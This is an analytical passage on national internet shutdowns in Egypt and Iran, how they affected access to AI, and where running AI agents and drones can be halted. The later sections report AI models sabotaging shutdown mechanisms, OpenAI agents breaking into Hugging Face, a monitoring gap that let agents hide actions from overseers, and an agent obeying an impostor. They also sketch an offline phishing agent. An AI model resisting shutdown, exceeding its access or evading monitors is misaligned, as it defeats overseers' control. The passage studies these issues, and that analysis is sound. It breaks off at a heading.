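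The government also cut off some of its own services. Its main website went offline, according to CircleID (2011). Eubanks (2011) pointed out on the engineers' mailing list that Egypt's Arabic-script internet domain also stopped working, because the regulator ran it.

### Ways around the cutoff

Landlines still gave some Egyptians a way to get online. Kuehne (2011) passed on a message from an engineer in California, who noted on the first day that calls into Egypt still went through. An Egyptian with a dial-up modem could therefore connect through an internet provider abroad for the price of an international call. French Data Network, a small non-profit provider, gave out a number and password for this. Google and Twitter set up phone lines where callers could leave voice messages, which the service then posted on Twitter.

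No one seems to have counted how many people used these methods. The OECD lists 1.2 million dial-up subscriptions in Egypt in 2009, so many households had a modem, but they had to find the foreign dial-up numbers without the internet. For most of the country's 23 million internet users, the practical change came on 29 January, when mobile calls resumed. Khalil (2011), in *Egypt's Twitter-less revolution*, reported from Egypt that evening that the internet was still off and suggested that the government considered the internet the greater threat.

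### Did the shutdown spread the protests?

The shutdown did not end the protests, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February. Navid Hassanpour, then a graduate student in political science at Yale, went further, arguing that cutting communications had helped the protests grow. According to Benton's *In Unsettled Times, Media Can Be a Call to Action, or a Distraction*, he argues that news and social media can keep people passive, watching events from the sofa. His main evidence is that on 28 January, protests that had centred on Tahrir Square spread to every part of Cairo, and by six in the evening the police had lost control and the army had moved in.

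Hassanpour supported this with a mathematical model. Slee (2011), a blogger who read the paper when the New York Times reported on it, describes the model as a version of a familiar kind, in which each person joins a protest once enough of their contacts have joined. A few people join without encouragement, and they prompt the rest to join.

In a model like this, cutting links can spread a protest. Suppose a woman will join once 30% of her contacts are protesting. Two of her ten contacts are on the streets, so she stays at home. Then the internet goes down and she loses touch with five contacts who were also staying at home. Now two of her remaining five contacts, or 40%, are protesting, so she goes out. If the five lost contacts had included the two protesters, she would have stayed at home. The model allows either result, so the argument depends on which links the shutdown actually cut,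 and nobody has that information for Cairo.

The timing also makes the shutdown's effect hard to isolate. 28 January was a Friday, when large numbers of Egyptians gather for midday prayers, and activists had already called for a "day of rage", so the crowds might have been just as large with the internet on. Mobile phone service went down at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated. Dainotti and colleagues note that the protests intensified and continued after the connection returned, which would be unexpected if the loss of media had been driving them. Hassanpour may still be right that the cutoff brought some people onto the streets, but evidence from one day in one country isn't enough to establish it.

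### The same order today

Nobody used chatbots or downloaded language models in 2011, so what the same order would do to AI now is a matter of inference.

People in Egypt would lose cloud AI services first. A question typed into ChatGPT in Cairo goes to a data centre that is probably in another country, and the answer needs a route back. If the providers withdrew their routes as quickly as in 2011, almost everyone in Egypt would be cut off from these services within half an hour. A service hosted inside the country might keep working if the government kept a national network running, as Iran later did. The data centres abroad would keep serving everyone else. An agent that someone in Cairo had started on a foreign server would also keep running, and its owner could not check on it or stop it.

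Downloaded models would behave more like the worm, so a laptop with Qwen 3.8 27B on its disk would keep answering questions. Its online tasks would fail until the routes came back, and could then continue, as the botnet did. Such a shutdown would mostly take AI away from people who had not downloaded a model.

A shutdown would slow the arrival of new copies, but how much would depend on which workarounds people found. A dial-up line carries at most about 7,000 bytes a second, so the 17 GB file for that model would take four weeks. A thousand-word answer from a chatbot is only about 6,000 bytes and would arrive in a second or so, so even a very poor connection would be enough to use a powerful model hosted abroad. Some people now have much better connections. *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (Schneier, 2025), an essay by a security expert and Zach Rosson of the digital rights group Access Now,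 lists Starlink satellite terminals and foreign SIM cards near borders among the current workarounds, although most people have neither. At 100 megabits a second, a satellite link could fetch the same file in under half an hour.

A government that wanted to stop only AI could filter internet traffic instead of disconnecting the whole country. Dainotti and colleagues found that Libya, a few weeks after Egypt's shutdown, restored its routes but kept blocking data with filters. Filters can also be selective, so a government could block the addresses of the main AI companies and leave banks and hospitals connected. This would do much less harm, but people could get round it with a virtual private network, which hides the destination of their traffic, and it would not affect models already on their disks.

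A complete shutdown would probably hurt the public more today than it did in 2011, because people now depend on the internet for much more. When the Taliban cut off Afghanistan for two days in September 2025, Schneier writes, flights stopped, banking was interrupted, and communities recovering from an earthquake lost emergency communications. He also argues that a shutdown would be hard to enforce in the United States, where the infrastructure is much less centralised. OpenAI and Anthropic are based there, so an order like Egypt's would be hard to carry out in the country where it could affect the developers of the most capable models.

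## Iran's internet shutdowns from 2019 to 2026

Iran's government kept most of the country's 90 million people off the global internet for 88 days in 2026, about sixteen times as long as Egypt's 2011 shutdown. According to New Lines Magazine's *Iran’s Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making*, this was the longest shutdown any country has recorded. Unlike Egyptians in 2011, many Iranians already used AI services at work, so there are first-hand accounts of how a long cutoff affected them.

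The government had cut off the whole country three times before, and its methods changed each time.

| Shutdown | Length | Method | Network inside Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | About 7 days | Cut international connections outright | Kept running |
| June 2025 | About 2 days in full, a week including the recovery | Discarded traffic but left routes in place | Kept running |
| January 2026 | 18 to 24 days | Withdrew the newer type of address, then blocked everything else | Down for about 9 days |
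| 28 February to late May 2026 | 88 days | Blocked everything except approved services and people | Kept running |

The length of the January shutdown is uncertain because service came back in stages, and each group of researchers chose its own end date.

### A network that works without the outside world

The last column of the table describes the *National Information Network*, the part of Iran's internet that can run without a foreign connection. It includes data centres, exchange points where Iranian providers pass traffic to one another, and Iranian versions of popular services. Policymakers who admired China's internet controls took up the idea in the early 2000s. Developers later built a video site to replace YouTube, several messaging apps to replace Telegram and WhatsApp, and Iranian search engines.

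When someone in Tehran opens a banking app, the request goes through the phone company to the bank's server without leaving the country. A request to Gmail has to cross the border, and most cross-border traffic passes through a few gateways that the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company manages. Blocking traffic at these gateways cuts off Gmail but leaves the banking app working. The government can therefore cut off foreign services with much less disruption at home than Egypt's 2011 shutdown caused.

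In November 2019, during mass protests, the government cut international access for seven days and left people with only the domestic network. Filterwatch, a research group that monitors Iran's internet, describes this as a fairly blunt disconnection. During the 2022 protests, the government shut down only mobile networks, and only at night. Traffic on fixed lines rose during those hours.

### Blocking traffic without withdrawing routes

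During the war with Israel in June 2025, Iranian networks kept announcing their addresses as usual while equipment inside the country discarded the traffic. Filterwatch points out that this made the shutdown harder to detect early on. Egypt's shutdown had been visible to anyone watching the world's routing tables, because providers there withdrew their routes.

*Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown*, by Anonymous, Niere and colleagues, reports measurements from a server the researchers had rented in Iran for an unrelated study of censorship. The server sent requests naming 9,000 popular websites to a second server in Germany, and the researchers recorded which requests the censors interfered with. In early June 2025, the censors blocked about 15% of the sites. After Israel attacked on 13 June, the censors blocked all traffic that used QUIC, a newer protocol that browsers use to load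 pages faster, and nearly 97% of address lookups made by one of the two usual methods. On the afternoon of 18 June, the researchers lost contact with their server for a week. They think changes like these could warn people that a shutdown is coming.

The next shutdown began during nationwide protests. From 28 December 2025 the authorities slowed or cut connections in particular districts and cities, and on 8 January the Supreme National Security Council ordered a nationwide cutoff. That afternoon, Iranian networks withdrew 98.5% of the country's newer IPv6 internet addresses. Filterwatch believes the aim was to push people onto the older IPv4 addresses, which Iran's filtering equipment handles better. At 22:15 IPv4 traffic also fell to almost nothing. An Internet Society graph shows that Iranian devices stopped answering test messages while the routing data looked normal.

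### Why the banks went down in January

The January shutdown was much harsher than the earlier ones because the government also turned off the domestic network, text messages, mobile phones and landlines. Online banking and government services depended on the domestic network and failed with it, according to Filterwatch's *A Month of Iran's Internet* (2026). A cash machine needs the bank's approval for each withdrawal, so any machine connected through the same network would have stopped too. Banking and local apps had worked during earlier shutdowns, according to Prakash's *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026).

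Some of the domestic network may have kept working throughout the January blackout. Filterwatch also describes a messaging app, run on servers inside Iran, that kept hundreds of thousands of people in touch during the blackout. But most of them may have used it only after 17 January, when the domestic network returned.

The government restored text messages first, then domestic services, then a few foreign ones. Google Search came back around 18 January, and much broader access followed on 27 January. On 12 February, traffic was still at 59% of its level before the shutdown.

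The authorities avoided the same damage when American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) reports that traffic on the three main operators fell sharply at about 10:30 that morning and reached nearly zero by 15:30, but the domestic network stayed up from the start. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, measured a drop of more than 98% from the week before. Some smaller Iranian networks, with only about 3% of the country's addresses, withdrew their routes for about a day.

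### Who stayed online

*Whitelisting* blocks everything except what is on an approved list, whereas ordinary censorship blocks only the sites on a forbidden list. Iran's authorities whitelist both services and people.

In late January the approved services included Google, Bing, Gmail, Google Maps, the main app stores, the PlayStation network, ChatGPT, and GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The list varied between providers. Instagram, Telegram and YouTube remained blocked, and people could reach them only with tools such as virtual private networks (VPNs), if at all.

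Approved people have "white" SIM cards, which connect to the whole internet even during a shutdown. Officials and state media had them first. In January a few merchants also got access at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, where they had to register their devices, promise in writing not to misuse the connection, and stay in certain parts of the building.

The government later sold access more widely under the name Internet Pro. The plan started with 500 users, who had to show a business licence and paid about 5 US cents a gigabyte for ordinary foreign traffic and 25 cents for sites that Iran normally blocks. In April the Chamber of Commerce confirmed that 91,000 holders of commercial cards would be invited to register, according to ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). Filterwatch takes these sales as evidence that Iran's international connections still worked and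 that the government was choosing whom to cut off.

Soon after the government ended the shutdown in the last week of May, device reachability in Iran was about 86% of its level before the cutoff, but traffic was only about 40%, according to *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (Associated Press, 2026). A month later, users said in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) that connections had become even slower and that Instagram and TikTok were very hard to reach even with a VPN. Late in the year, a parliamentary committee was considering tighter controls, according to *Iranian Regime's Parliament Moves to Tighten Internet Controls* (Galestan, 2026), an article on an opposition group's website that cites a Tehran newspaper.

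### What the shutdowns cost

ASL19, a group that works on internet freedom in Iran, collected estimates of the losses from Sattar Hashemi, the communications minister, and Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, and published a calculation by its own fact-checking project, Factnameh. ThePrint's *Iran's 70-day internet blackout cripples businesses, threatens mass layoffs* (2026) includes an estimate that NetBlocks, which monitors internet outages, gave Bloomberg. Iran International's *Iran's internet curbs choke AI startup opportunities* (2026) cites another from the Tehran newspaper Shargh.

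| Estimate by | Period | Total | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi, January | Per day only | | $32–38 million |
| Kolahi, April | Per day only | | $30–40 million direct, $70–80 million with indirect losses |
| Factnameh, April | 66 days of both 2026 shutdowns | More than $2.5 billion | About $41 million |
| NetBlocks, May | About 70 days | More than $2.6 billion | About $37 million |
| Shargh, May | 60 days | 3,000 trillion rials | $30–40 million |

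Factnameh is the only one of these whose method is fully public. It multiplies the country's daily output by the share that comes from the digital economy:

**daily loss = annual GDP ÷ 365 × digital economy's share of GDP**

The International Monetary Fund put Iran's output at $371.2 billion a year, or about $1,017 million a day. A deputy minister put the digital economy's share at about 4%, so the daily loss comes to about $41 million.

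The formula assumes that the digital economy earns nothing during a shutdown. This is too pessimistic for Iran, since domestic services ran for most of the time and some grew. Soroush Plus, an Iranian messaging app, gained more than 9 million users in the two months to 30 April. But the 4% was already a reduced figure. The same official said the share had once been 4.72%, which would raise the daily loss to $48 million. The formula also leaves out losses outside the digital economy, such as those of a factory that couldn't reach a foreign supplier.

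NetBlocks has a public online calculator for shutdown costs, but Bloomberg's article does not explain how the $2.6 billion total was calculated. It is about $37 million a day, close enough to Factnameh's figure that the two may have used similar methods. Hashemi's ministry did not publish its calculations, and Kolahi cited "estimates" without saying whose. The figures agree well, but this does little to confirm them if they all come from the same official statistics.

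The sources disagree outright on two figures. Kolahi told a Chamber of Commerce meeting that direct losses were $30–40 million a day and indirect losses about the same, for a total of $70–80 million. The Associated Press reported that he put indirect losses at twice the direct ones, which would bring the total to $90–120 million. The transcript that ASL19 published supports the lower total. Iran International converts Shargh's figure of 3,000 trillion rials to roughly $4 billion, but at the exchange rate the same article uses for internet packages, it is about $1.8 billion, which fits Shargh's daily figure.

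Payande (2026), a researcher in Tehran who interviewed ten business owners, technicians and users, gives a lower estimate in *The price of access*. It puts the broader cost at hundreds of trillions of rials a month, or at most about $20 million a day.

At $40 million a day, the 88-day shutdown cost about $3.5 billion in direct losses, or nearly 1% of Iran's annual output. The $90 million estimate for Egypt was about 0.05% of that country's annual output. In all the Iranian figures, the shutdown's cost is hard to separate from the war's, because bombing, inflation and a US blockade of Iranian ports were also hurting the same businesses.

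### Lost work and human harm

Nobody seems to have counted the jobs lost to the shutdowns. Hashemi said about 10 million people work directly or indirectly in the digital economy, but that is the number of people whose jobs are at risk. A senior member of the Chamber of Commerce spoke of a "huge wave" of unemployment without giving figures. Payande's interviews point to layoffs in software, marketing and finance.

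Small sellers who depended on Instagram were among the worst hit. DW reports an estimate that people lost $185 million in income from Instagram, Telegram and WhatsApp in January, and that online businesses lost 50% to 90% of their revenue. Iran's vice president for women's affairs said the blackout hurt women most, because most self-employed sellers on these platforms are women. Amir, who runs a clothing business in Tehran with 50 to 60 employees, told Bloomberg that the job cuts came mainly from "the digital siege, not the bombs".

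The worst harm of the January shutdown was probably that it helped conceal a massacre. Security forces killed thousands of people while putting down the protests, and the blackout made it much harder for anyone abroad to see what was happening. No one can say how many of them would have lived if the internet had stayed on.

The shutdowns also disrupted daily life. A writer in Tehran with surgery booked four days after the January cutoff arranged for a friend to drive her because she feared that phones and ride-hailing services might not be working (Liberties' *Anxious Observers, Trapped*). During the war the authorities blocked incoming international calls, so families abroad could not phone their relatives. Index on Censorship's *Offline by decree* (2026) reports that the authorities texted people threats of prosecution for connecting to the global internet but did not text them air-raid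 warnings.

### What got through

Satellite connections were the main way for people without official access to reach the outside internet. SpaceX's Starlink sends data between a small dish and satellites overhead, so its users do not need an Iranian telecoms company. "There's no wire for the government to cut," the satellite expert Jonathan McDowell said in an NPR story (Michigan Public, 2026). Experts estimated that Iran had around 50,000 terminals in May 2026, according to another NPR story (WUKY, 2026). An activist was working on ways for each terminal to serve up to 50 more people, but even that would have left 96% of Iranians offline.

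Using Starlink has been a crime in Iran since 2025, with a sentence of up to two years. Officials searched Tehran for dishes and jammed the signal. According to Eikdar, Amir Rashidi, an Iranian internet security researcher, told IranWire that military-grade interference disrupted about 30% of Starlink traffic early in the January shutdown and more than 80% by 10 p.m. However, Filterwatch saw no direct jamming of Starlink in the first days of the war, although interference with satellite navigation signals continued.

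Starlink made its service free in Iran in January, but the terminals became expensive. Filterwatch heard of terminals selling for up to $4,000, about double the price earlier in the month, while Payande's interviewees reported prices of up to $2,000.

Some terminal owners shared their connections by running a small VPN server at home, which friends elsewhere in the city reached through ordinary domestic internet lines. Filterwatch estimated that this could let each terminal reach up to 20 times as many people. The method worked because the government had left the domestic network on for the sake of banks and businesses.

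Other people bought access on the black market. Anyone with an Internet Pro connection could resell it, and sellers also offered *configurations*, settings files for tunnelling traffic through the remaining gaps in the shutdown. Payande's interviewees paid 4 to 7 million rials per gigabyte, roughly $2.50 to $4.40 and 40 to 50 times the pre-war price. The Associated Press reported that a gigabyte sometimes cost $7.50 in Tehran, and Filterwatch's interviews found prices from $0.88 to $17.65 (Filterwatch).

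Some people without any connection carried files on USB drives, and state media gave out an FM frequency for news in case television failed. Foreign broadcasters can also reach a country on shortwave radio, whose signals travel thousands of kilometres by bouncing off the upper atmosphere. Listeners can get news this way but can't send anything back, so they can't use radio broadcasts to query an AI model abroad.

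### Which AI services Iranians could reach

Access to AI varied widely between the shutdowns. A woman in Tehran told NPR that in June 2025 ChatGPT worked when Google did not, though she didn't know why. She asked it whether her building would be a target, and it could not tell her but offered some safety advice (Michigan Public, 2025).

In January the authorities seem to have let ChatGPT through deliberately. Filterwatch lists it among the approved services, and the Iranian site Eghtesad Online (2026) reported that the public could again use "certain artificial intelligence platforms" before general access returned. The anonymous blogger voidr3aper-anon also lists the Chinese service DeepSeek. None of these sources gives an official reason. Filterwatch believes the government approved the listed services to revive the economy while keeping social media closed. If that is right, the government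 considered AI services useful enough to restore within three weeks, while it was still blocking Instagram.

The 88-day shutdown was much stricter for most people. In *From 80 Days Around the World to 80 Days in the Dark*, the engineer Dalir writes about former colleagues still in Iran and lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the coding assistants Copilot and Cursor as completely blocked on day 80. Shargh reported that developers could not reach such tools reliably, which suggests that some occasionally got through. Dalir exaggerates in writing that every VPN had stopped working, since Amin, who works in AI at an Iranian software company, was using one when he spoke to Bloomberg. Amin said his work had slowed dramatically and at times stopped, and that he probably would not qualify for Internet Pro.

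Programmers also lost the ordinary tools that AI coding depends on. They could not reach public code libraries, and the copies inside Iran were months out of date, with downloads that often failed. Automated jobs on foreign servers could keep running, but their owners could not see the results. Dalir adds that the blackout cut off cryptocurrency transfers, the main way Iranian developers had received pay from abroad.

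### People who ran models at home

There is very little evidence about local AI use during the shutdowns. The only specific account is in *Internet Blackout in Iran and Local Alternatives*, a short summary on the news aggregator AI-Radar. It reports that local models such as Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B were a valuable resource after more than 400 hours of blackout, which puts it in late January. The summary does not name the original post's author or link to the post, which could not be found, so it is best treated as a second-hand report from one anonymous person.

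The account is technically plausible. By the formula for memory, Gemma 3 12B needs 6 GB at 4 bits per weight and Qwen3 8B needs 4 GB, so either would run on an ordinary gaming computer. The author used them because ChatGPT, though available at the time, would not help users get around the censorship. Someone with a local model could switch to a version with the safeguards removed.

AI-Radar's claim that local models give people "uncensored information" needs some caution. Google and Alibaba released their models in 2025, months before the protests began, so neither contained information about the events Iranians most wanted news of.

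Few people could have started using a local model during the longer shutdown. Dalir writes that nobody could run one unless they had downloaded the weights beforehand, and he lists weights among the saved files that became "treasure". He also writes that 8 GB of weights on the black market cost as much as a week's groceries. At $2.50 to $7.50 a gigabyte, the download would have cost $20 to $60, when the minimum wage was just over $90 a month.

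For anyone who could buy a little data, using a hosted model was cheaper than getting a copy of one. A thousand-word answer is about 6,000 bytes of text. Even if the web page and encryption made it a hundred times larger, a gigabyte would carry more than 1,600 answers, at half a cent each or less. The shutdown made it expensive to get a new copy of a model, but a person with a working black-market connection could keep using the best models abroad for very little money.

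### Copying models over the domestic network

A government could use whitelisting against AI by approving foreign banks, suppliers and medical services but not AI companies. This would be harder to get around than filters that block only AI companies' addresses, because most VPNs would fail too. Rashidi says in RFE/RL's *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access* that other governments could copy Iran's controls fairly cheaply, because Iran adds them to existing equipment instead of rebuilding its network as China did.

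Models already in the country could still spread. While the domestic network is on, people can send weights to one another over it, and the owner of a powerful computer can let friends use a model remotely, just as Starlink owners shared their connections. The authorities could look for this traffic, but encryption would make it hard to tell apart from other private traffic between homes and servers.

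The government could prevent this sharing by turning off the domestic network too, as it did in January. That shutdown also took the banks offline, and the government turned the network back on within about nine days.

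## AI agents and drones cut off from the network

Models on home computers kept running during Iran's internet shutdowns, but most of their owners could no longer use them for anything online. A company that runs AI agents can deliberately impose a much narrower restriction by taking away a model's tools while letting it continue to produce text. OpenAI did this several times between July and October 2026. Armies try something similar when they jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but this is becoming less effective because a drone with an onboard target-recognition computer can finish its attack without the link.

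### Where an agent can be stopped

Taking away a model's tools works because the model can act only through the program that carries out its requests. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that this program is ordinary software that its operator can stop by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes.

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, thinks such controls are necessary because asking the model to stop is unreliable. He cites more than 100,000 trials by Schlatter and colleagues on 13 models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions instead of the user's message. He accepts that these tests were artificial and show only that the behaviour is possible.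 He also cites an agent that was too obedient. It shut itself down and deleted its files when a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's told it to.

He lists six places where someone can halt a running agent. The first three columns of the table follow his list, which assumes a commercial service. The last column applies the list to an agent that runs on its owner's computer.

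| Place | What a halt there leaves going | Who controls it in a commercial service | Who controls it at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Instructions it has already issued | The model's provider | The owner |
| Links to tools and online services | The program, which may retry or find another route | The firm that set up the agent | The owner, and each service at the other end |
| The server running the program | The model, and any new copy of the program started elsewhere | That firm or its cloud company | The owner |
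| The servers running the model | The program, with its requests already sent | The model's provider | The owner |
| The processors | Chips that people already have | The chip maker or a regulator | The owner, once the chip is sold |
| The electricity supply | Everything the agent has already done elsewhere | The utility or data centre | The utility, unless the owner has a battery or solar panels |

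The person running a copied model controls most of the points where it could be stopped. Outsiders still control the power supply and the online services it connects to. Cutting the power to one home computer usually means blacking out the neighbours as well. Acting through online services is more useful, because a bank or an email company can close an account without knowing where the agent using it runs. Hugging Face did something similar in July 2026. According to Perez, it detected and stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. However, Hugging Face could only stop the agents after they had got in.

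In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposed building AI chips that run only with a valid licence, so that outsiders could stop the chips from working by refusing to renew it. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need to be made harder to bypass, and that every country with access to the chips would have to cooperate. The proposal would not affect gaming cards that people already own.

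### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI's measures differed in how much they stopped. The table's first three rows come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and the last comes from the company's September report, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What could continue |
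|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the July attack on Hugging Face | Its most advanced models' research runs, if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Runs without those abilities; code execution came back "fairly quickly" in a more restricted form |
| Two weeks in the summer | Reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, on the latest models meant for release | Smaller-scale training and testing |
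| August | Work on Astra, an upcoming model, that did not meet stricter security rules | Work on Astra that met them |
| 20 September to 1 October | All training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models | Inference without tools, and less capable models |

The last measure is the clearest example of stopping actions without stopping all computation. The weights stayed on OpenAI's disks, and by the measure's wording, a researcher could still type a question into one of OpenAI's best models and read the answer. But the model could not search, run code or use any other tool, so a person had to carry out whatever it suggested.

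OpenAI had made the end of the pause conditional on confirming that it had closed the gap in its network controls, and on further tests in which people or software attack a system to find its weaknesses. It used teams of AI agents for these tests, and they found previously unknown software flaws. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and "internal inference" on 1 October. The word "internal" suggests that the pause covered OpenAI's own research and left its customers' agents running. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company barred internet access when it resumed, so the restriction on the models' outside connections outlasted the 11-day pause in computation. OpenAI also tightened access to its model weights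 to guard against copying.

OpenAI itself bore most of the burden. It reported that the new security standards caused great expense and delayed its research, and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference being monitored. The collateral damage was very small compared with that of a national internet shutdown because OpenAI could stop individual runs.

Even with that much control, stopping the September run took longer than planned. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, a serious alert calls in its safety, security and research staff, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

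Stopping an agent's actions also requires knowing about them. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI systems for safety, reported in October on a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness they found would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its working systems, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

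All of these measures depended on OpenAI owning or controlling the machines. The owner of a computer running a copied model can do the same thing more easily, by unplugging a network cable, but nobody else can pause the model's tool use without affecting anything else.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut their systems down. The bill had not become law by early October.

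The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of the four after a serious incident, such as interference with a shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from its monitors, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company would also have to preserve the weights, so an order under the bill would pause a model without erasing it.

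The bill also lists milder steps for the department to consider when it writes the rules, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that rely on it to a backup or an older version. Disabling a capability comes closest to what OpenAI did in September. The department would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill covers a company only if its system took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, the company offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Someone running Qwen 3.8 27B at home doesn't meet the last two conditions, and the bill separately exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. A developer that only publishes weights also seems not to be covered, since a download is not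 obviously a hosted service. However, Homeland Security would revise the definitions every year and would have to consider how developers make their weights available, so it might try to extend them.

Perez credits the bill with being the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a system that is already running. He criticises it for leaving out servers, processors and the power supply, and for not setting the order in which companies should apply its measures. Existing law does less, and he found binding requirements to stop an AI system in only seven of the 40 laws, policies and company frameworks he examined from the United States, Europe and Asia.

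A blunt order can also cut off people it does not target. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export-control powers to order Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July, and American users lost a service for nearly three weeks. Anthropic objected that other public models offered comparable abilities.

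### Drones that finish without a link

The small attack drones that Ukraine and Russia launch in large numbers send video to a pilot, who steers them by radio. A jammer drowns out the signal by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The link often fails in the last few hundred metres of the flight, where the drone is low and close to the jammers around its target.

Onboard guidance can steer a drone over the last stretch of its flight, after it loses its link to the pilot. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. A computer on the drone then finds the same object in each new camera image, measures how far it has moved from the aiming point and steers to correct the difference. It needs neither the pilot nor satellite navigation. In more advanced designs, the software has been trained to recognise categories such as tanks or trucks and can look for a target itself.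 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone of this kind, the V2U, in June 2025.

The best-known figures on how much this helps come from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. In March 2025 she put the success rate of drones without onboard guidance at 10% to 20%, and of drones with it at 70% to 80%. The average number of drones needed for one hit is one divided by the success rate:

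**drones per hit = 1 ÷ success rate**

This falls from between five and ten drones to fewer than one and a half.

Onboard guidance may help less than Bondar's figures imply. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London reported in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Compared with the 20% to 40% that did, onboard guidance raises the success rate by a factor of about two to four, whereas Bondar's figures imply 3.5 to eight. None of these numbers comes from a controlled trial. Pilots, weather and jamming vary along the front, manufacturers have an interest in good results, and a drone that reaches a tank doesn't always destroy it.

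The computer needs little power. Ukrainian investigators found a module from Nvidia's Jetson Orin range in the V2U, and the smaller modules in that range draw about 7 to 25 watts. At 15 watts, a ten-minute flight uses 2.5 watt-hours, a fortieth of a large laptop battery. The motors of a small attack drone draw hundreds of watts, so the computer barely shortens the flight. The software can also be much smaller than a chatbot, because a network that only has to recognise a few kinds of object can have a few million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Qwen 3.8 27B.

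Once a drone is in the air, four of the six places where an agent can be halted are inside it: the model, the program, the processor and the power supply. Its attack no longer involves an online service that could refuse it. Defenders can shoot drones down or catch them in nets, but they have to stop each one separately. Before launch, a blackout could delay charging for units without generators, and an internet shutdown could delay new software for units without memory sticks.

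Jamming is part of the reason these drones exist. Manufacturers added onboard guidance because the radio link kept failing. Both armies also fly drones that unreel a thin optical fibre behind them to carry video and commands, which radio noise can't affect. A jammer also disrupts every other radio on its frequencies, including those of the army using it. Just as jamming led to drones that don't rely on radio, frequent government network shutdowns could give people who want their agents to keep working a reason to build them to need the network less.

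### Does cutting the network stop most harm?

The argument for stopping AI by cutting its links is that a model's output harms nobody until something carries it into the world. Most of the channels that AI systems use today run over a network, so on this argument, cutting the network would stop most of the harm.

The first premise is true almost by definition if "channel" includes a person who reads the output and a computer-controlled motor. The second is plausible for the agents that businesses use, which work through email, browsers and online accounts, but no one seems to have counted these channels.

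Besides these two premises, the conclusion requires that the cut come before the action is complete, that the agent or its owner have no other route, and that serious harm be spread across channels roughly in proportion to their number. The last assumption is the weakest, since one drone strike can do more damage than thousands of scam emails.

Perez's research suggests that physical systems may be harder to stop than online ones. He had two language models from different companies independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Among the 1,213 he kept, about 80% had no stop of any kind. When AI had spread false information or caused economic harm, somebody could usually have intervened, but nobody had clear legal authority to do so. When it had acted physically, as vehicles and robots do, the technical means of stopping it were mostly missing. The classification depends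 on the accuracy of the two models and the news reports they used, but the difference is consistent with the drone case.

#### An agent that sends phishing emails

Phishing emails trick people into giving up passwords or money. Suppose an agent on a laptop runs Qwen 3.8 27B, writes such emails and sends them through an online account. This is the strongest case for the argument that cutting off the internet stops an AI agent, because without a connection the agent can neither send anything nor read a reply.

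It can keep writing, however. An email of about 150 words is 200 tokens, which takes ten seconds at 20 tokens a second. If left plugged in for the five and a half days of Egypt's shutdown, the laptop could write about 47,000 emails and send them when the connection returned, although a spam filter would probably detect so many. Emails sent before the cut would still be in people's inboxes. The fake login page they link to would probably be on a rented server elsewhere and keep collecting passwords.

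The email company could close the account and the server's host could remove the page without disconnecting anyone else. The agent's program might then open another account, and the companies would have to act again each time. The measures in the AI Kill Switch Act would help if the agent used a large company's hosted model, because that company could suspend the account or block the pattern of use. They would not affect a model running on the laptop itself.

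#### A person who follows a model's advice

Cutting the network does not stop an offline model from having effects through people who ask it for advice and act on it. OpenAI's September measure would not have prevented this either, because a researcher could still read an answer and carry it out by hand.

Cutting the connection can still make the model's advice worse or slow the person's plan. The model can't look up facts it lacks, and models of this size lack many. The person may also need to order materials, move money or recruit others, which usually involves a network. A cutoff could delay someone who needs a rare chemical from abroad, but would hardly affect someone whose plan needs only what is already in the house. The remaining defences are those ordinarily used against people, such as police work and controls on dangerous materials.

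#### A drone in flight

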